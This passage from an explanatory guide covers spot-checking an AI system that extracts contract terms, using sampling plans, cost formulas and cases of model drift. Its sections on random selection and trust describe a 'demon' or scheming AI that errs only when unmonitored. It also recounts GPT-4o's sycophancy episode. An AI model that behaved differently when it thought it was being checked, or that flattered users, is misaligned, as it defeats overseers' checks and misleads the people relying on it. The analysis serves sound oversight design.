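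The table's figures are long-run averages. At a 2% error rate, 950 contracts cover fewer than two full cycles, so a single office's results could differ a good deal from these averages.

### How to respond to one error

Hryniewicz considers the return to full checking after a single error the weakest point of Dodge's plan, because staff have to keep switching between full and partial checking. The return would also be a mistake for an office whose system never changes. After 50 clean checks, the office's estimate of the error rate is 1.7%, and one error raises it only to 3.3%, which is still below break-even.

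An error found in a spot check may mean that the system has changed. At a 1% error rate, spot checks on a tenth of 2,000 contracts find two ordinary errors on average. Over the same 2,000 contracts, the office can expect one real change, which eventually shows up as an error too. So when a spot check finds an error, there is about a one in three chance that the system has changed. The expected error rate is then 7.3%, and the office should go back to checking everything. If changes came only once in 10,000 contracts, there would be ten ordinary errors for each real change, the expected rate after an error would be 2.7%, and the office should keep spot-checking.

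Quality engineers developed several gentler responses to an error. In a 1951 plan by Dodge and Mary Torrey, the inspector continues with spot checks after an error and returns to full checking only if another turns up within the next k checks. With k at 30, an office whose system errs 2% of the time would not return to full checking after just over half of the errors it found in spot checks. But if the error rate had jumped to 20%, the office would usually accept about nine more wrong contracts before finding a second error. Another of their 1951 plans also has the inspector check the next four items immediately after an error. The chance of finding another error among those four is 59% at a 20% error rate and 8% at a 2% rate.

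Other plans have several levels of spot checking. In a 1955 plan by Lieberman and Solomon, an inspector who finds enough good items in a row starts checking a smaller fraction, and one who finds an error goes back a level.

Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, made another change to what the inspector does after finding an error. In one of their plans, the inspector draws one item from each block and, if it is bad, checks the rest of that block before returning to full checking. If the office uses blocks of ten and its error rate has risen to 20%, checking the other nine contracts would take 45 minutes and catch an average of 1.8 errors, which would otherwise have wasted 180 minutes.

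Dodge's plan resets the count to zero after an error during full checking, but a version by the Russian statistician Yuri Belyaev instead adds i checks to the number still needed. This is almost the same as the office's greedy rule, under which each error adds 20 checks. If i is 20 and the error rate is 5% or more, an inspector following Belyaev's plan will, in the long run, end up checking every output, whereas Dodge's plan always returns to spot checks eventually.

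### Inspection levels in military standards

Dodge's plan suits a continuous stream of items. For goods that arrive in lots, the best-known rules come from the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), known as MIL-STD-105E. An inspector draws a random sample from each lot and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on how many sampled items are defective. The standard covers data, records and administrative procedures as well as goods, so an office could treat each week's contracts as a lot.

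Inspection starts at a normal level and moves to a tightened or reduced one depending on the results. Each level has its own tables for the sample size and the number of defective items allowed.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two lots rejected out of five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Five lots in a row accepted |
| Normal to reduced | Ten lots in a row accepted, few defectives in their samples, steady production, and a judgement that reduced inspection is desirable |
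| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected or only just accepted, irregular or delayed production, or other conditions that warrant it |
| Tightened to suspended | Five lots rejected under tightened inspection |

After a suspension, inspection doesn't resume until someone has corrected the problem, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Qualifying for reduced inspection takes much longer than losing it. With lots of 50 contracts, the office would need ten good lots, or half its pile, before it could move to the reduced level, because the military wrote these rules for suppliers who deliver for years. Unlike Dodge's plan, the rules also take irregular production into account, which ends reduced inspection even if no defective item has turned up. The equivalent for the office would be an announced update to the system or a new type of contract. The inspector also applies the rules separately to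 each class of defect, so the office could be at the reduced level for renewal dates but still at the normal level for price caps.

The Department cancelled this standard in 1995. Its cancellation notice, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1)* (1995), directs buyers to civilian standards such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4. The military's successor, *MIL-STD-1916*, keeps the three levels and adds rules for continuous sampling. An inspector can return from tightened to normal inspection only if there has been a long enough run without a defective item and someone has corrected the cause of the earlier ones. The second condition is harder to meet with an AI system, since the office may never learn why the system misread a notice period. A clean run could then mean that the problem is gone or just that no similar contract has come up.

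Both sets of rules remain in use through ASTM, a standards organisation. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (2024) reproduces most of MIL-STD-1916, and another ASTM standard contains the older rules.

### How large the fraction should be

Hryniewicz credits the statistician Frank Anscombe with the first cost-based plan of Dodge's type, in 1958. Anscombe assumed the process deteriorates after some average number of items and the error rate varies evenly between zero and twice the break-even rate. A simpler calculation for the office, which doesn't come from a published plan, gives a one-line rule.

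Let N be the average number of contracts between changes, q₀ the error rate before a change and q₁ the rate after it. Before a change, each spot check takes c minutes and saves q₀L minutes on average, for a net loss of c − q₀L minutes, or 4 minutes when q₀ is 1%. Over N contracts, the net loss from spot checks is fN(c − q₀L) minutes.

After a change, each error has a chance f of falling in a spot check, so an average of (1 − f)/f errors pass before the office catches one. At f = 10%, this is nine errors, whatever the new error rate. Each missed error loses the office L minutes, but the office also saves the time it would have spent on full checking. The net loss per missed error is therefore L − c/q₁ minutes, where c is the number of minutes it takes to check a contract and q₁ is the new error rate. For example, if L = 100, c = 5 and q₁ = 20%, there are five contracts for every error, so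 not checking them saves 25 minutes and the net loss is 75 minutes.

Adding the two losses gives

fN(c − q₀L) + (L − c/q₁)(1 − f)/f

and the fraction that makes the total smallest is

f = √[(L − c/q₁) / (N(c − q₀L))]

With N = 2,000, the office gets √(75/8,000), or about 9.7%. If the system is very good before a change and very bad after it, the rule is roughly √(L/(cN)), which gives 10%.

The total changes slowly near the best fraction:

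| Fraction checked | Net time lost on spot checks (minutes per 2,000 contracts) | Lost to missed errors after a change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 160 | 3,675 | 3,835 |
| 5% | 400 | 1,425 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 800 | 675 | 1,475 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 300 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 75 | 4,075 |

An office that picks half or double the best fraction loses only about a quarter more time. This helps because N is the number it knows least about. If changes are four times as common as it assumed, the best fraction is only twice as large. The size of the change matters even less. The rule gives a fraction of 7.9% for a jump to 10% and 10.6% for a jump to 50%.

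The rule ignores false alarms, each of which triggers about 35 contracts of full checking under Dodge's plan with i at 30. Including them lowers the best fraction to about 8%. The rule also assumes that each check finds every error, and that the office returns to full checking as soon as it finds one and stays there until someone fixes the problem. Finally, it assumes that the work never ends. With a 10% fraction and an error rate of 20%, finding the first error takes an average of 50 contracts, so spot checks take more time than they save in roughly the last 50 contracts of the pile.

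Dodge instead chose f to limit the chance of missing a jump to some unacceptable error rate over a given number of items. An office that checks 10% of contracts has a 95% chance of finding at least one error within about 150 contracts after the error rate jumps to 20%. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often the error rate changes, but someone has to decide how long a delay in detecting a jump is tolerable.

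### Why the draw must be random

Spot checks give a fair estimate of the error rate among unchecked contracts only if the choice of contract has nothing to do with whether the output is right. Staff who choose for themselves will usually break this condition. If they pick contracts that look messy, the record will overstate the error rate, and the office may go back to full checking unnecessarily. If they are busy and pick short ones, the record will understate the error rate.

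Hryniewicz lists three ways to draw a fair sample of one in ten. The inspector can check each item with a 10% chance, check every tenth item, or check one random item from each block of ten. Checking every tenth item is risky if the items follow a pattern. For example, if each supplier's file holds one main agreement followed by nine short annexes, the office might check only annexes. Drawing one item from each block avoids this, but once that item has been checked, everyone knows the rest of the block will go unchecked. Only the first method, a separate draw for each item, keeps the chance of a check at 10% regardless of what was checked before.

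Predictable checking is most dangerous if the system behaves differently when it expects a check. Dodge's 3.5% limit assumes a constant error rate. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan guarantees a different limit without that assumption. Hryniewicz gives this limit as (1 − f)/(1 + if), which is 22.5% for the office. He credits Leon White with showing in 1965 that this limit applies when an all-knowing "evil demon" is trying to outsmart the inspector.

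The demon gets everything right during full checking and everything wrong during spot checks. On average, nine wrong contracts get through before a spot check exposes one. The office then checks 30 contracts in a row, finds them all right, and returns to spot checks. This cycle repeats, so on average nine in every 40 contracts go out wrong. Quality engineers often criticise this limit as unrealistic, since a machine that makes bolts can't detect when its output is being checked. Whether that criticism applies to a particular AI system depends on what the system can detect about how people will use its output.

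The demon knows the current phase, but not which contracts the office will check. If it knew that too, it could get every unchecked contract wrong, and there would be no useful limit on its errors. The office should therefore choose contracts to spot-check at random after the system has produced its output, and keep the selection where the system can't read it. It should also send contracts to the system in the same way in both phases. If staff ask for page references only during full checking, for example, the request reveals the phase.

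### Checking risky contracts more often

A purely random sample prevents less loss than one weighted toward contracts that are likely to be wrong or where an error would do more harm. Under the short version of the square-root rule, contracts with four times as much at stake should be spot-checked at twice the rate. The full version gives them an even higher rate. With 400 minutes at stake and a 1% error rate, a spot check takes only 1 minute more than it saves on average, and the best rate is 43%.

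The office can check some contracts more often without skewing its record, as long as it knows the chance each contract had of being drawn. It weights each checked contract by 1 divided by that chance, so a contract with a 5% chance counts as 20 contracts and one with a 40% chance counts as 2.5.

Suppose the next 500 contracts include 400 ordinary ones, of which the office checks 5%, and 100 valuable ones, of which it checks 40%. It checks 20 ordinary contracts and 40 valuable ones and finds one error in each group. The unweighted error rate is 2 in 60, or 3.3%. After weighting, the error in the ordinary contract counts as 20 and the error in the valuable one as 2.5, so the estimate is 22.5 errors in 500 contracts, or 4.5%.

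Weighted estimates are less stable. Without the single error in an ordinary contract, the estimate would have been 0.5% instead of 4.5%. If the two groups have similar error rates, these 60 checks estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 30 checks drawn evenly. The office accepts a less precise overall estimate to get better protection where more is at stake.

Weighting can't correct for contracts that had no chance of being checked, so the office should give even its safest-looking contracts a small chance and record that chance next to each result. Staff can still check anything that looks odd. They should log those checks separately and correct any errors they find, but leave the results out of the estimate, because nobody knows what chance those contracts had of being picked.

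### Trust as reduced monitoring

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models occasional checking and defines trusting someone as monitoring them less. In its game, two players meet repeatedly, and in each round each player either cooperates or defects (takes advantage of the other). Finding out what the other player did lowers a player's payoff.

A player who uses the trusting strategy starts by cooperating, then monitors every round and copies the partner's last move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber defections by more than a threshold, the player cooperates every round and monitors only with probability p. If monitoring then reveals a defection, the player goes back to monitoring every round for the rest of the game. In the main simulations the threshold was 3 and p was 25%. Dodge's plan is similar, except that the return to full checking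 is not permanent.

Perret and colleagues also include a strategy that exploits trust by cooperating until it reaches the threshold and then defecting every time, much like White's demon. By their formula, the exploiter gets away with about 4 rounds of defection in a 50-round game when p is 25%, and about 21 when p is 4%.

The simulations had 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing better. The trusting strategy survived even with exploiters around. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strong, the trusting strategy was the most common one at intermediate monitoring costs. Monitoring less, by lowering p from 25% to 4%, increased cooperation in two games where the partner had less reason to cheat, but reduced it in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

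Returning permanently to full checking after one error works well against a deliberate exploiter. White's demon could get nine wrong contracts through on average and then no more. For an honest but imperfect system, the same policy is wasteful. If the system has a 1% error rate and the office checks 10% of contracts, the office would find an ordinary error after about 1,000 contracts on average, and from then on it would lose 4 minutes on every contract for no benefit.

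Perret and colleagues fixed the threshold and p instead of looking for the best values, and a threshold of 3 would be far too low for the office, whose estimate of the error rate is still 7.7% after three clean checks. Their finding that the trusting strategy did well when players sometimes defected by accident also doesn't carry over to the office. The strategy did well because an accident nobody notices doesn't start a round of retaliation, but unnoticed errors are the problem the office is trying to solve. The study includes no data on AI systems, though Perret and colleagues compare their exploiter to a scheming AI, one that appears to share its developers' goals until they relax their oversight. They suggest that a version of the model fitted to experiments on AI control could help in designing audits.

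### Letting a cheap check choose

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use a quick check to decide which outputs need a slower, more thorough one. The quick check, which might be another AI model's opinion, gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The thorough check, such as a careful human review, is always right by assumption. The user can accept each output, reject it or run the thorough check.

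If the score is calibrated, meaning that 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are right, the best policy has two cut-offs. The user rejects outputs below the lower one, accepts those above the upper one and checks those in between. The office has already ruled out extracting the terms by hand, so it needs only the upper cut-off. It should accept a contract that scores above 0.95 and check it otherwise, which is the break-even rule applied to one contract at a time. A calibrated score can still be useless. If the system is right 98% of the time and every contract scores 0.98, the score can't help the office choose which contracts to check. The score saves the office time only if some contracts fall below the cut-off.

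Real scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Selective Strong Verification, adjusts the cut-offs as it goes. The user sets a target α for the share of wrong outputs that get accepted, and another for the share of right outputs that get rejected. The algorithm also sends a small random fraction of the outputs above the upper cut-off for a thorough check. Without spot checks, the scores could drift upwards until nearly everything was accepted, and nobody would see the errors.

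The upper cut-off moves only when a check finds a wrong output. If the output's score was above the cut-off, the cut-off rises by η(1 − α)/f, where η is a step size and f is the chance that the output would be checked. If the score was below the cut-off, the cut-off falls by ηα/f. Outputs between the two cut-offs always get checked, so for them f is 1. Dividing by f is the same weighting that keeps the office's record unbiased. With α = 10%, η = 0.01 and a 10% chance of a spot check above the upper cut-off, a wrong output caught there raises the cut-off by 0.09, and a wrong output between the cut-offs lowers it by 0.001. On average, these movements cancel out when 10% of the wrong outputs score above the upper cut-off.

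Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong outputs that are accepted stays below α plus a margin that shrinks as wrong outputs accumulate. They assume nothing about the quality of the cheap check or the order of the queries, which may depend on earlier results. Dodge's 3.5% limit, by contrast, holds only if the error rate is constant.

They tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. On the puzzles, an AI model proposed one digit at a time, and a single wrong digit could ruin the whole puzzle. With a thorough check on every step, the model solved 44.2% of puzzles, using 5.32 thorough checks per puzzle. With quick checks alone, it solved 33.6%. With both targets set at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% using 2.87 thorough checks, 46% fewer than when every step got one. Tightening the targets to 0.1% raised the number of thorough checks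 to 3.31 without solving any more puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores from quick checks were less decisive. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on those problems with 2 thorough checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when every answer got one.

A fixed α doesn't match what the office wants, because it limits the share of wrong contracts that get accepted, while the office cares about the share of accepted contracts that are wrong. If α is 15% and the error rate is 2%, 0.3% of all contracts would be both wrong and accepted. That is stricter than the office needs, since it would do better to accept everything. At a 20% error rate, 3% of all contracts would be wrong and accepted. If the office accepted half the pile, 6% of the accepted contracts would be wrong, which is above break-even. Kiyani and colleagues also note that the guarantee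 is an average over all outputs. The errors that get through could all be in one kind of contract.

The margin in the guarantee is also large for small jobs, because it depends on the number of wrong outputs. At a 10% error rate, 1,000 contracts include only about 100 wrong outputs. With a 10% chance of a spot check and 95% confidence, the margin is more than 100 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out nothing. Getting the margin down to 10 points takes nearly 10,000 wrong outputs, or about 100,000 contracts. In the experiments, the error rates settled near their targets of 15%, so the algorithm may work well with far fewer outputs than the proof needs to guarantee it.

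## What makes a good record out of date

The best fraction of contracts to spot-check depends on how often the system changes and how much worse each change makes it, and the office guessed both. It assumed that the error rate jumps from 1% to 20% about once in every 2,000 contracts. Documented cases suggest that many real changes are smaller, last days or weeks, and are hard to tell from bad luck.

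A record of 50 clean checks describes one system doing one stream of work. The system includes the model (the trained network that produces the text), settings such as how long the model reasons before it answers, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each request (the system prompt), and the software that decides which text reaches the model. A developer can change any of these without changing the model's name. The work can also change, if new kinds of contract arrive or staff start using the system for harder ones.

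### Claude Code, March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. More effort generally gives better output, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance, and high effort had sometimes made the screen appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

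On 26 March Anthropic changed its software to delete the model's earlier reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, to make restarting cheaper. The deletion was supposed to happen once, but a bug repeated it at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

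On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Together with other prompt changes, the line made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

| Dates in 2026 | What was different for users |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower default effort, and lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
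| 7 to 9 April | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 10 to 15 April | Nothing |
| 16 to 20 April | Length limits in the system prompt |

The changes did not affect the API, which other companies' software uses to call the models. An office that sent its contracts to Claude Opus 4.6 through the API could have kept relying on its record. If it had used the same model in Claude Code or Claude Cowork, which the changes did affect, its record would no longer have applied.

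Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could confirm them. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March, but found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first could not reproduce the problems through its staff's own use or its tests. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of testing. It appeared only in resumed sessions, and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. The length limits had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found their effect only after it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

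Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Press coverage also lagged. Fortune (2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) followed on 16 April. Anthropic had already fixed the first two problems by then, although some users may not yet have installed the corrected version.

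Anthropic explained the effort change in a message inside the product and later added notices at startup, but most users still kept the medium setting. In its account, Anthropic mentions no such notice for the other two changes.

Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar, she counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. There were none in early March and about ten a day afterwards, which fits the date of the effort change. However, she dated the decline to around February, before any of the changes Anthropic identified. One company's log also can't fully separate a change in the tool from a change in the work, but it is much stronger evidence than the anecdotes users were sharing online.

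A change of this size might not matter to the office. If a 3% drop on a test meant three more wrong contracts in a hundred, the office's error rate would rise from 1% to 4%. It would lose another 3 minutes per contract, but accepting would still be better than checking. The office would also be unlikely to notice the change. At 25 contracts a day, it would have handled about 75 between Thursday 16 and Monday 20 April, and spot checks on a tenth of them would have found no error nearly three times in four.

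### When users complain and the developer finds nothing

The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* reports similar complaints from August 2024, when many replies to a Reddit post agreed with its claim that Claude had been "dumbed down." Alex Albert of Anthropic responded that an initial investigation had found no widespread problem and that Anthropic had not changed the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model or its inference pipeline, the software that runs the model.

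After similar complaints in April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained why he thought drift was impossible. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Clinton said that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same unchanging model file and run the same software.

Neither the complaints nor the denials came with data that would settle the matter. The Decoder suggests that a system might also seem to decline because people get used to it and expect more, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next, or because computing resources sometimes run short.

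A year later, however, similar complaints were traced to the part of the system that Clinton had described as uniform. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in how the company ran its models. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic spread requests across servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. In late August, a second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a third sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration.

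Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and began deploying fixes on 2 September, but the routing fix didn't reach all platforms until 18 September. Anthropic's tests had missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they relied on examples that users reported.

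Two customers using the same model name during those weeks could have had very different experiences. About 30% of active Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, while fewer than one in 200,000 requests made through Google Cloud did. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so misrouted messages clustered. If the office had run fifty contracts through one long conversation, most of them might have gone to the wrong server, but if it had sent them as fifty separate requests, probably only a few would have.

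A wave of complaints and the developer's first denial are each modest evidence about whether a system has changed. In both 2025 and 2026, the reports that later proved right at first looked to Anthropic like normal variation.

### An update that users liked

Anthropic's tests missed changes that made answers worse by almost any standard. OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was harder to measure, because many users preferred the worse version.

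OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

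OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, caused the problem in combination. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, so the new signal probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. It also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, so the update was silent for anyone not watching closely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first, shorter account of the rollback, put the number of people using ChatGPT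 each week at 500 million.

An office that checks extracted terms against the contract would probably have kept a valid record through that weekend, though OpenAI reports no results for tasks like extraction. But a record of whether staff were satisfied with the system's advice could have improved while the advice got worse. For example, a manager might write that a price cap looks reasonable and ask whether the system agrees. If the system starts agreeing more often, the manager sees fewer apparent mistakes. A check therefore has to compare the output with something other than the user's opinion.

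### Changes of format and changes of ability

Whether a change looks like a decline also depends on what counts as an error. The best-known study of changing AI systems, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks.

One task was to write short programs to solve 50 easy problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. But the June version usually put extra marks around its code for display in a chat window, and those marks stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed them, the share of correct programs in June was 70%, up from 52% in March. Whether GPT-4 had become better or worse at programming therefore depended on whether the extra marks counted as an error.

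Both results are useful, because a person who copies code out of a chat window would have seen an improvement, while a company whose software ran the answers automatically would have seen its product fail. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, a developer who built on GPT describes coming to trust one kind of behaviour, until "the behavior changes without you knowing". An office whose software loads extracted dates straight into a database could have the same trouble if the system started writing "1 March 2027" instead of "2027-03-01". That failure would probably be obvious, unlike a wrong date in the right format.

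The result that drew the most attention was that GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* criticised the first version of the study because all 500 of its test numbers were prime. In the article's own test of 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime), the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On this account, the model's habit of guessing had changed, but its mathematical ability had not. The article adds that a model's capabilities come mostly from its long and expensive initial training, while developers regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper training afterwards.

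The revised study by Chen and colleagues found the drop from 84% to 51% on a balanced set of 500 primes and 500 composites. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which composites to use. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, and the March version could rule these out in one step. The critics excluded every number with a factor below 30, which leaves only about one composite in twenty. The March version was therefore better on a mixed set of numbers, but both versions were mostly guessing on the hard ones.

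Part of the change came from the model no longer showing its working. Chen and colleagues had asked it to reason step by step, but its average answer fell from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June.

The June model's record would depend heavily on the mix of primes and composites it was given. Because it called almost every number composite, it was right about half the time on an evenly split set and would almost never be right on primes alone. On numbers drawn at random from the whole range, it would be right about 89% of the time, because 89% of them are composite.

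The two versions also made different mistakes even where their overall accuracy was similar. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. So on 4% to 8% of the questions, the March version must have been right and the June version wrong, and on up to 4% the reverse. Some answers change even when the model doesn't, because its output is partly random. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 3% to 7% of its answers differed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

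Chen and colleagues' study compares only two dates. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every month or every day. Chen and colleagues describe the shifts *ChatLog* found as mostly below 5%, so the largest drops in their own study may not be typical of ordinary use.

### When a more accurate system gives worse results

An update that changes which cases a system gets wrong can make a person's record of it misleading, even if the update raises accuracy. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with a game. Workers hired online decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer and earn nothing.

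Marvin started out 80% accurate, and its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. A worker who always accepted its answers, or never did, earned nothing on average. The worker could make money only by learning which boxes Marvin got wrong, and the game showed the payoff after each decision.

After 75 of the 150 boxes, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update limited Marvin's errors to part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and their earnings improved. For others, it also introduced errors on boxes that Marvin had previously got right. Those workers did worse than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they made expensive mistakes while learning the new pattern.

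An update could make Marvin more accurate and still cost a worker nearly all her earnings until she works out what happened. Out of 100 boxes, a worker who knows the original pattern accepts 80 correct answers and earns $3.20. Suppose the update moves all of Marvin's errors onto boxes that she trusts. If she goes on accepting 80 answers, 65 are right and 15 are wrong, and she earns 20 cents.

Bansal and colleagues tested only one kind of artificial task, and performance recovered as workers learned the new pattern. So a more accurate Marvin could still have been worth having over a long enough game. But the office would learn much more slowly than the workers, because it gets no payoff after each contract.

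Suppose again that the office has 900 standard contracts with a 1% error rate, which it accepts, and 100 unusual ones with a 20% error rate, which it checks. Errors and checking together take 1,400 minutes. An update then cuts the error rate on unusual contracts to 1% but raises it to 15% on 100 of the standard contracts, all from one supplier. The overall error rate falls from 2.9% to 2.4%. But if the office keeps checking only the unusual contracts, it loses 2,300 minutes to errors in the standard ones and spends 500 on checks that are no longer needed, for a total of 2,800. If it knew about the change, it would check that supplier's contracts instead, and the total would return to 1,400.

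Standard training doesn't prevent an updated model from making new errors on cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, credit risk and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The retrained models were more accurate on every task, but they got right only 40% to 76% of the cases that the first models had got right. Penalizing new errors during training raised these figures, up to a point with little loss of accuracy.

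*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends this training method by adapting the penalty to individual users, but it doesn't repeat the experiment with the game. The evidence that a better system can lower joint performance therefore comes mainly from the original study, though the reasoning is simple enough to be convincing without much data.

### What a version name guarantees

An office can avoid some of these changes by asking for a fixed version of a model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind an ID will stay the same for as long as the ID exists. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, IDs no longer include a date, so an ID without one can now refer to a fixed version.

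The promise doesn't cover aliases, the shorter names that Anthropic accepts for some earlier models. In 2025 Anthropic moved each alias to the newest version of a model, typically within a week of that version's release, and recommended specific versions for production use. OpenAI also has aliases, and according to its *Changelog*, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to "gpt-5.6-sol". An office that logs only the alias may not know later which model produced its results.

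OpenAI tells developers to expect a model's behaviour to change between dated versions, and doesn't count these changes as breaking its promise of compatibility. The same instructions could work differently after an upgrade from one dated version of GPT-4o to the next. A record built on one version therefore applies only partly to the next, even if their names are nearly identical.

A system can also change while its model stays the same. In August 2025, the routing fault degraded answers from Claude Sonnet 4 without any change to the model's name. Repairs can change outputs too. Anthropic noted that correcting how the model chose words might slightly alter some answers, and that a few users might need to readjust their settings. In the Claude Code case, the default effort and the system prompt changed, but the model didn't. People working in an app therefore need to log its version as well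 as the model. Anthropic's *Changelog* for Claude Code lists changes by version number and date, and a short command shows the installed version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists announced changes to ChatGPT, although OpenAI acknowledged that in April 2025 the notes didn't include enough about the GPT-4o update.

Providers eventually shut down fixed versions of their models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists models due to shut down, with their shutdown dates and recommended replacements. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave notice that it would remove three older image models from its API on 1 December, and recommended the same newer model for all three. Users had six months to prepare, but after that they could not keep using the model they had tested.

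A retirement is the easiest change to deal with because everyone knows when the old record ends. Before switching, the office can run the replacement on contracts it has already checked and compare the answers. But staff may treat the recommended replacement as a better version of the same system and carry over the whole record. Two versions with similar scores can make different mistakes, as the medical exam results show.

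### When the work changes

A system that never changes can still become unreliable if its inputs change. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model made by Epic Systems to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, reports that the hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because it was raising alarms without good reason. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital and had weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis.

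Staff could see this problem quickly because false alarms interrupt people. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss real cases of sepsis, staff would have taken longer to notice, since they also get no alarm when a patient is healthy. Distribution shift in the office would mostly cause errors that are hard to notice in the same way. If the company bought a competitor, the competitor's contracts might put notice periods in an annex that the system tends to overlook. The database would fill up with plausible but wrong dates, and nobody could tell from the 50 clean checks on the old contracts.

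The office can also cause the shift itself. After 50 clean checks on short standard contracts, staff are likely to trust the system and give it longer ones, then ones with several amendments. Each step seems small, and nobody ever decides that the work has changed. If the error rate is 1% on standard contracts and 20% on unusual ones, the overall rate passes the 5% break-even rate once unusual contracts make up about 21% of the work.

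People can also make the work harder without changing the documents. Suppose the office has been extracting three terms per contract, and 2% of contracts have contained an error. If errors in different terms are independent, each term is wrong about 0.7% of the time. The office is pleased with these results and starts asking for ten terms. The system is as accurate on each term as before, but about 6.5% of contracts now contain an error, which is above break-even.

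This kind of drift can also make an unchanged system seem to decline. AI as Normal Technology reports that one explanation favoured by people who doubted the 2023 complaints about GPT-4 was that users notice more of a system's limitations as they use it more. Someone who has moved from easy requests to hard ones will see more mistakes and may reasonably conclude that the developer has changed something. If the log includes the kind and length of each document and the number of terms requested, the office can compare similar requests before it blames the system.

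## Detecting a change and deciding how much of the record to keep

The office can use the log to see which contracts its record covers, but not to detect an unannounced update. It can detect one by rerunning a fixed set of test contracts on a schedule, and also by continuing to spot-check live work. The test contracts quickly detect a change in the system but can't detect a change in the work, while spot checks detect both, but slowly.

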